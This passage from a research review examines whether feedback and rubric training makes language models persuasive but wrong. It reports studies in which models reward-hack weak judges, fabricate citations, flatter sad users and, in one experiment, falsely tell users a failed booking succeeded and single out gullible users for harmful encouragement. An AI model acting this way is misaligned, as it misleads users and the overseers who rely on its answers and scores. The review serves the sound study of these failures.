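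The ablation also uses a narrow definition of reward hacking, which requires accuracy to fall while the reward rises. In the original experiment, accuracy fell only about two points, from a level already close to guessing. The experiment was important because people accepted more wrong answers while accuracy stayed roughly flat. A model whose accuracy stays around 50% could still learn to argue better for its guesses, but nobody showed the new model's arguments to human evaluators.

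### The reply from the original team

Wen and colleagues stand by their interpretation. They reply that they deliberately used a flawed reward to imitate flawed supervision. They say they didn't prompt the models to deceive, train them on deceptive examples or directly reward deception. In their view, using a reward that a model can exploit doesn't mean they intended the model to mislead people.

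They also defend the realism of the setup. They say that popular reinforcement learning software often truncates long texts, and that many companies may not be able to afford full-length inputs, though the largest AI companies may. They withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters with limited time can't check a long source for every answer. Earlier studies of human judges had also withheld QuALITY passages.

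Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in those studies had help that the reward model lacked. Depending on the study, the judges could hear an opposing argument, ask questions, or use a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

The point about hurried raters is a good one. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers even though they could use a search engine, and a rater who doesn't check a source is little better off than one who doesn't have it. But the evaluators in this experiment did have the passage, and before training they rejected more than half of the wrong answers in both reading runs. A reward model that never sees the passage therefore understates how well they can catch errors.

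The raters' lack of time is also no reason to hide the story from the policy. Chatbots do sometimes lack the facts they need, as when someone asks about a drug without listing their other medicines, and developers want them to learn to say so. But in the reading task the policy had to choose an option every time, so it couldn't say that it lacked information.

The reply also describes the experiment as a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a particular flaw in order to study it. This is a reasonable description, but it claims less than the paper did, which presented the setup as a standard pipeline with widely accepted rewards. A model organism can show that a flaw can cause persuasive error, but not how often ordinary training has that flaw.

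### What survives the dispute

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they don't dispute that evaluators accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers. The experiment therefore remains good evidence that optimising against a poor reward can produce arguments that fool people, even if nobody intends this. The failed replication weakens the programming result less than the reading result, because most of the problem descriptions were intact and the reward measured something real about each program. Still, nobody knows how large the effect would be without the cuts.

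The 24-point rise can no longer be used as an estimate of what standard preference training does. In the reading task, the policy could rarely find the right answer and the reward model could never check it. Those conditions favour persuasion over accuracy about as strongly as an experiment can without explicitly asking for persuasion.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that such behaviour has already occurred in products trained on their own users' feedback. But they argue that this experiment provides little evidence about training on paid annotators' judgements.

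Both teams' results fit the narrower conclusion that a model can raise its score by sounding right when neither it nor its grader has the information needed to identify the right answer. The same kind of training can make the model more accurate if both have that information. Neither team varied the model's access and the grader's access separately, so the results don't show whether a model with the information would stay honest when its grader can't check its answers.

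### A model that knows and a rater who doesn't

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied that situation with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see a table of each product's features and price, but the customer couldn't. During training, a larger language model played the customer, deciding whether to buy something and then rating the service.

When the simulated customer gave its rating straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction but made the purchases worse, until customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the trained assistant claimed that two of the three on offer had it, when none did. Another version, trained on ratings that the simulated customer gave after learning whether the product met its needs, admitted in the same example that none of the televisions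 had 8K.

Two hundred people then used one version or the other.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1, where 0 means buying nothing) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

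Before they knew the outcome, people were about equally happy with both assistants, so their ratings barely showed that one assistant was misleading them. Among people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well the assistant had served them.

The assistant always had the product table, so the missing-text objection to Wen's policy doesn't apply here. It made false claims because its reward depended on what the customer believed at the time. The grader's ignorance alone therefore seems enough to cause false claims, at least when the grader can't find out the truth before rating.

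The study has its own weaknesses. The training ratings came from a language model rather than people, and the human participants worked through ten shopping scenarios with prewritten replies. No participant used the assistant as it was before either kind of training, so the table compares two trained models and doesn't measure how much more misleading one of them became during training.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) also gives a theoretical argument for the same conclusion. It analyses raters who see only part of what an AI system does, and proves that under certain conditions, training on their ratings always produces a policy that makes its performance look better than it is, goes to unnecessary lengths to make a good impression, or both.

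### Seeing the question is not always enough

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against a possibility the ablation left open, that newer models don't exploit their graders. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult competition mathematics. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each question and solution in full and judged whether the final answer was correct.

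The trained model's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, while its reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less reliable, because the model was learning to write incorrect solutions that the judge accepted. Training with an exact answer checker reached about 77% accuracy. In other runs, the same model also acted as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge decided, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer.

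The policy and the judge both had all the relevant material, but the judge's ability was limited. It solved only about two thirds of the problems when it tried them itself. A grader therefore needs both the relevant material and the ability to tell whether an answer is right, even as the policy improves. Because the judge was a language model, the experiment can't show whether people would have accepted the same solutions.

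### Invented evidence in released models

Released models also support answers with invented evidence, one of the habits that Wen and colleagues described. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked models 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine. The main analysis covered twelve versions of openly available models, including some from before and some from after the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

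Fabrication rose from 4.8% before that training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the trained models, but not in the three untrained ones. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect. Naboulsi also built a simple preference model based only on surface features of the citations, not on whether the works existed. It ranked the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

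A rater who counts references without looking them up would therefore reward this behaviour. That doesn't prove raters caused it, because a model that has learned to follow instructions will try to supply citations when asked, whether or not it knows any. Naboulsi had also predicted that training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, but the data didn't show this. Naboulsi's verdict on whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". To settle the question, someone would have to change the reward during training and compare the results, as Wen and colleagues did with their correctness reward.

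### Later work with human evaluators

None of this later work repeats Wen's comparison of people's false positive rates before and after training with the text restored. The closest recent human study, *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), concerns models that answer questions about images. It reports that when reinforcement learning improves a model's performance, the remaining mistakes don't necessarily become easier for people to spot. The researchers used human judgements to build a set of 2,728 examples that separates obvious mistakes from elusive ones. They then trained three models with a larger penalty for wrong answers to questions whose answers people had found hard to check.

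The models became more accurate than versions trained for accuracy alone, including on the questions with elusive mistakes. In a study where evaluators didn't know which model they were judging, the remaining mistakes also appeared easier to detect. The result suggests that developers can make reducing the persuasiveness of errors a separate goal, but it doesn't show that ordinary training had made errors more persuasive.

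The evaluators in Wen's reading task had only three minutes, but giving evaluators more opportunity to check answers may not be enough to protect them from being misled. *Confirmation Bias*, a 2026 paper on human oversight of AI, reports an experiment in which people became more confident in a system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

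## Training models to be warm, persuasive or well liked

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, persuasion was a side effect of a reward meant to represent correctness. Other researchers have targeted manner deliberately, by training models to sound warmer or selecting the replies most likely to change someone's mind, and then counted the errors. OpenAI did something similar with a live product in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up ratings to the rewards for a new version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering.

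### Teaching a model to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tried to make models' tone warmer without changing the facts. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from conversations donated by ChatGPT users, adding empathy, informal wording and validating phrases. GPT-4o was instructed to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, by training each a little further to imitate the rewritten replies. This training used no ratings of the models' answers and no reward that the models could hack.

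Each model answered the same questions before and after warmth training. TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam questions) supplied 500 each, and a test of whether models promote conspiracy theories supplied 125. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marks against human ones. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

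The researchers also added sentences to the questions in which the user disclosed a feeling, an attitude to the chatbot or a mistaken belief.

| What the user's message contained | Additional errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

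These figures come from several separate calculations, so small differences between rows mean little. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly, but sadness widened it by more than half. In the paper's example, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

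The paper's abstract gives the rise in errors as 10 to 30 points, the figure most people will have seen. This is well above the 7.4-point average for plain questions, so it seems to describe the worse combinations of model, task and message. A rise of 7.4 points is still large for models that made few errors to begin with, and it represents an average increase of 60% in the error rate.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this from people, who soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect relationships. Warm language and avoiding contradiction therefore probably appear together in training text, so a model that learns to be warmer may also contradict users less. This would explain why sadness made the problem worse, but the researchers didn't test it. They also compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so GPT-4o may have softened some facts along with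 the tone without the researchers noticing.

### Separating warmth from fine-tuning

The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so general damage from the extra training probably doesn't explain the rise in errors. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, and shorter answers contained more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

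The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. If fine-tuning itself had caused the extra errors, the cold models should have made more errors too. Instead, their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

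The comparison between warm and cold versions is cleaner for Qwen and Llama than for GPT-4o, because the researchers used identical training settings for both versions of Qwen and Llama but had to train the cold GPT-4o more gently because its training was unstable. Instructing the models to be warm, with no further training, also tended to increase errors, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

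*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes how much of the lost accuracy came from warmth. It argues that a warm model should be compared with one fine-tuned on the same data with no particular tone. Using such controls, it attributes much of the loss to the data rather than to the warm rewriting.

That is hard to reconcile with the cold models, which learned from the same conversations and mostly didn't get worse. Both results could hold if imitating these replies reduces accuracy somewhat and a terse, direct style restores it. Ibrahim and colleagues had no neutral version, so we can't tell from their data how much of the gap between the warm and cold models comes from warmth lowering accuracy and how much from coldness raising it.

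Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. A reply to the man on warfarin could be kind and still tell him not to take ibuprofen. The researchers leave open whether such training would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

None of this work measured what readers believed. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a separate experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was badly wrong. If warmth training both adds errors and makes people less suspicious of them, the two effects would compound, but nobody has shown both in the same models.

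### Choosing replies that change minds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), the largest experiment on persuasion, did measure its effect on people. In the study, 76,977 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model in each conversation to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group that had no such conversation.

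Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was to fine-tune a model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. The other used a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn, according to the preprint, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Shapira and colleagues analysed this best-of-several procedure, which doesn't retrain the persuading model.

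The reward model here learned only from changes in participants' opinions, which were a more direct reward than a rating. Participants weren't asked whether they liked a reply or thought it accurate.

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search score the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted those above 50 as accurate. Its scores correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.84. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate.

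| Comparison | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply, two Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, same models | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The reward model added 2.3 points to the two Llama models' average effect on opinions of 7.3 points, a gain of nearly a third. The loss of accuracy was small by comparison. For models that companies had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5, the reward model added only about 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

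Training on persuasive material doesn't have to reduce accuracy. In the second row, it made claims more accurate and had no clear effect on persuasion.

The third row shows a much larger loss, but it is harder to interpret because OpenAI made both versions of GPT-4o and the researchers couldn't see how their training differed. The newer version was more persuasive and less accurate, and these differences may have come from one change in training or from two unrelated changes. The newer version was not the one that OpenAI withdrew in April.

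### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Models may persuade by making many claims, and make more errors as the number of claims grows. Hackenburg and colleagues found more support for this explanation than for the simplest one, that falsehoods persuade because a model can invent better evidence than actually exists.

Researchers randomly assigned the models one of several persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling a model to present facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

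The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was less accurate when told to use facts and evidence. It then made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. Multiplying these averages gives roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two, but also at least fifteen accurate ones instead of fewer than eight.

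To test the effect of falsehood directly, the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information. Inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, and persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a change that was not statistically significant. An interval calculated from the p-value runs from a loss of about 1.7 points to a gain of 0.3, so the instruction can't have made the model much more persuasive. But the rise in inaccurate claims was too small to show what a large increase would do. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

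The number of claims doesn't fully explain the gain either. In the Llama models, using the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The 0.3 figure comes from comparing different instructions, so it may not apply exactly here, but most of the gain probably came from something else about the chosen replies.

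If falsehood is a by-product, a developer could in principle remove the false claims and keep most of the persuasive effect. Until then, listeners would still hear those claims. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, without asking for inaccuracy, they estimated that 30% of claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

This is close to persuasive error but not quite the same. Participants reported their opinions on policies, and few such opinions are simply right or wrong. The main measure doesn't show whether people believed the false claims, and the true ones might have changed their minds. A more persuasive model also doesn't have to be less honest, since good debaters win with sound arguments too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now beats experts at changing opinions on social and political issues, in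 a study whose human competitors included four world debating champions.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company said the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

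OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

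An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.2 higher than an answer that agrees with a mistaken user, while the thumbs data score the agreeing answer 0.5 higher. With 80% of the weight on the main signal, the correction scores higher overall by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06. With 60%, the agreeing answer scores higher by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.08. Training now favours agreement, although only the weights have changed.

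OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but none of the standard evaluations that could affect the decision to release the model tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users'. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

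The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it counted, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward came from. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will pass a test that counts them. The standard evaluations didn't depend on users' approval, but they weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, so only the testers gave any warning.

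The episode shows that a major developer can release a model that users like and soon judge it unfit for use. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not shown what happens if only the thumbs data are removed. OpenAI also published no comparison of factual accuracy before and after the update. Its remedies included testing for sycophancy before release, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, and being willing to block a launch on testers' judgement even when the A/B results look good.

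### Training on simulated users

Five months earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had tested training a model to earn a thumbs-up from users, in a setting where almost nothing but the reward varied. They used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and supplied the feedback. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations that had earned especially good or bad feedback, then repeated the process.

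In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users reacted badly when told about the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to give it.

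The simulated users were built to reward bad behaviour, so it is not surprising that the model learned it. Williams and colleagues also tested a population in which very few users rewarded it. They gave the users in the therapy-like conversations short descriptions that made them sound either independent or easily led, and only the easily led users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It still learned to do this when the descriptions differed in some way other than gullibility.

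An average would hide this kind of harm, because 98 of every 100 conversations look fine when a test samples users at random. On published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the models often scored about the same as before training, and in the 2% case there was no difference.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data, though it improved the models' scores on the safety tests. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying but steered users away from booking, which is harder to spot.

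No real people took part, and the researchers describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. The experiment can't be used to estimate how many people would give a thumbs-up to encouragement they later regret. It does show that a model can learn to give such encouragement even if few people reward it, provided the model can identify them.

### How a user differs from a paid annotator

Users and annotators also differ most on that condition. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer. It can only learn tactics that work on annotators in general. But it can learn about a user from the prompt and any conversation before it, and it may have access to earlier conversations too. If the man on warfarin has already said how much he is looking forward to a painless weekend, the model can infer which answer he probably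 hopes for. The exception is annotators who rate their own conversations with the model.

The man with the sore knee and the annotator also want different things from the answer. He would like to be told that he can take ibuprofen. The annotator doesn't share that wish and is paid to apply instructions, which may say to put truthfulness first. Annotators can still miss errors, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, but they have one less reason to prefer a particular error.

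Users also have an advantage, because they may learn how things turned out. A traveller whose ticket doesn't exist will find out at the airport. Feedback given straight after the answer can't reflect what users learn later, which is why Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant improved when its simulated customers rated it later.

Williams and colleagues expected annotators to be harder to exploit than users, so they treated Wen and colleagues' results with human evaluators as a cautious estimate of the effects of training on real users. The failed replication has since removed much of the support for that inference.

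### The distance to ordinary annotation

No analysis of ratings can fully separate the effects of length, confidence, friendliness and correctness, because these qualities overlap in the rated answers. In the experiments on warmth, persuasion and simulated approval, researchers avoided this problem by changing the training target themselves and comparing the results. These experiments show that training for manner can lower accuracy, sometimes in models whose scores on standard tests hardly change. A survey of which answers people prefer can't show this effect because it involves no training.

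But in each case the researchers chose how strongly to train for the trait and left out most of what normally counteracts it. Ibrahim and colleagues trained on warm replies that no annotator had chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues rewarded changes of opinion and gave no credit for accuracy. Williams and colleagues wrote weaknesses into their simulated users. Paid annotators reward a mixture of manner and accuracy, and when they can see that one answer is more correct, they usually pick it. The effect of training on that mixture depends on the proportions, which none of these experiments measured. The GPT-4o update did use real people's ratings, but they came from users rather than paid annotators, and OpenAI changed several other things at once.

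Most of the evidence also concerns older models, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and their contemporaries. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest releases.

The result closest to ordinary practice comes from OLMo, a family of openly available models. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that OLMo models became more sycophantic during direct preference optimization, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. An altered version of the training, called reliance shaping, kept the gains in reasoning and mathematics while sycophancy stayed near its level before this stage. This worked in three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, but the result is less certain for the largest, which had become only slightly more sycophantic under the standard training. It therefore seems possible for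 models to make these gains through preference training without becoming much more sycophantic.

Even this doesn't show that annotators' preference for manner was responsible. Preference datasets can include comparisons made by language models as well as people, and a model that agrees more with its users hasn't necessarily become better at convincing them of something false. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on annotators' actual ratings and another on the same ratings, corrected wherever annotators missed an error, and then comparing how often people accept each copy's wrong answers.

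## What models learn from checklists of things to include

Checklist rubrics are meant to replace a rater's overall impression with explicit criteria. A criterion such as "warns of bleeding" gives no points for a confident tone. But in the rubrics researchers have examined, most criteria reward an answer for including something, and few penalise errors. In one experiment, a model trained on such rubrics learned to write much longer answers that covered more material and contained more mistakes.

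### A benchmark written by doctors

OpenAI released HealthBench, a widely used medical benchmark, in May 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations and roughly 48,000 criteria for marking a model's reply. The criteria range from facts the reply should include to jargon it should avoid, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The language model GPT-4.1 checks whether a reply meets each criterion.

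*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is the sum of the points for all the criteria it meets, including negative ones, divided by the total of the positive points, and a result below zero counts as zero. In one example, a doctor asks about a haemophilia patient who keeps bleeding despite treatment. Telling the doctor to call for emergency help at once earns 10 points, and failing to do so loses 10. Mentioning intravenous fluids earns 7, and giving a specific dose of clotting factor earns 8. A reply that mentioned only the fluids would therefore get 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, which counts as zero.

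HealthBench assigns each criterion to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the criteria by what the judge has to check instead. Criteria about style and communication carried 8.6% of the weight, and those that require the judge to verify that the reply's statements are true carried 7.8%. Accuracy counts for more than 7.8%, because another 31.6% of the weight rewards specific statements the doctors wanted to see, and a reply that gets such a statement wrong shouldn't earn the points.

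### From marking answers to training on the marks

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions with rubrics written by GPT-4o. The best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench than a model trained on a judge's overall marks without a rubric. Using the same general criteria for every question worked less well than writing criteria for each one.

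In a separate test with HealthBench's own prompts, rubrics written by a language model from reference answers worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics. Models trained with these rubrics scored 35.9% and 34.8%, compared with 23.9% for a model trained on overall marks alone.

These are large gains, but in the main comparison GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training scores and graded the final test. If the model had learned to exploit this judge's mistakes, its test score would have risen too. Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, designed an experiment that could distinguish such exploitation from real improvement.

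They trained a version of the same small model separately on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large, automatically generated collection. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 made up the reference panel that rescored the answers. The panel played no part in training, so a widening gap between its scores and the training judge's would point to a problem with the judge. To look for problems with the rubrics, the researchers also had the three models, without seeing any rubric, compare answers from before and after training.

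### Credit for things the answer doesn't contain

With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine: wrong share of new credits | Science: wrong share of new credits |
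|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 65% applies only to new credits. Part of the rise may come from the judge's ordinary errors, which will make up more of the new credits once a model stops making real gains, even if they are no more frequent than before. But ordinary errors wouldn't explain why the training score kept rising after the panel's score had stopped. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in medicine under the weak judge.

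Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 wrongly awarded credits and found three common causes. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit for meeting only part of a compound requirement. For example, a criterion might require an answer about warfarin to mention bleeding and suggest talking to a pharmacist, and the judge would accept an answer that only suggested the pharmacist. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer never said. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a loose match, such as a remark about "side effects" where the criterion required a warning about bleeding. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

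In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that satisfied it, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed the generic statements and kept the required content, the two graders gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Removing the required content therefore lowered the rate of credit by only 11 and 25 percentage points more than removing the generic statements did. If GPT-5.5 sometimes left traces of the required content behind, the true difference would be larger.

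In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge gives it full credit. Their remedy includes revising the criteria during training.

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model improved even when trained with the weak judge. Its HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 before training to a peak of 0.293, then slipped to 0.277. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. So the weak judge's mistakes reduced the gain and, late in training, reversed part of it.

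The researchers also found a way to detect the turning point without a panel. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, sampled its answers, and measured how much less likely the same model was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to produce such answers unprompted. It tracked the panel's score in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing in mid-training, long before the training score showed a problem. But the gap measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't detect faults the rubric doesn't cover.

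### Better by the rubric, worse without it

The medical run with the strong judge showed no problems on any of these measures. With the rubric, the three panel models preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without the rubric. The table gives the average ratings before and after training, on the experiment's own medical prompts and on HealthBench.

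| Quality | Medical prompts | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

On the medical prompts, completeness rose by 1.07 points and factual correctness fell by 0.85. Conciseness fell much further, as the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The same pattern appeared with all three models. Overall quality fell even more with the weak judge, so a better judge reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

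The instructions to the judges may have exaggerated the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a response that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but they heavily penalize the kind of answer that the training produced.

The scale for factual correctness also counted errors instead of measuring the share of claims that were wrong. An answer with one or two wrong claims got a 5, and one with three or four got a 3. A model that triples the length of its answers will lose points on this scale even if the same share of its claims is wrong. Another analysis in the paper suggests this may have happened. For the same prompt, answers that met more of the criteria for including things tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and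 more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of incorrect claims was no higher (−0.01).

The evidence that the trained model made more false statements per answer is therefore stronger than the evidence that a larger share of its statements were false. The number of false statements still matters to a patient, because someone who reads thirty claims about a medicine and acts on the one that is wrong gets little benefit from the other twenty-nine.

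### Why the weight falls on additions

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause lies in what the rubrics reward. They class a criterion as presence-based if it gives credit for something the answer contains, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear layout, and as absence-based if it gives credit for avoiding something, such as a false statement or irrelevant material. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of their medical rubrics. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

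| What the judge checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A topic, list or specific fact appears | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Safety advice or a disclaimer appears | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication are good | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| The statements are correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Something unwanted is absent | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

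The model improved most on disclaimers, which it can add to almost any answer without knowing anything about the case. It also learned to include many more of the facts in the rubrics, which changes the content of its answers as well as their manner, and improves them if the facts are right. But the model could also add other claims. False ones would usually not lower its score, because no criterion covered them, and a true one that happened to match a criterion would raise it.

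HealthBench is less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on the presence of content and 22.5% on its absence. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 HealthBench criteria to mark Google's AI search summaries, and reports a similar split by count, with about 70% of the criteria describing content to show and 30% describing content to avoid. Not all the negative criteria concern errors. In the haemophilia example, the 10-point penalty was for leaving out the advice to call for help.

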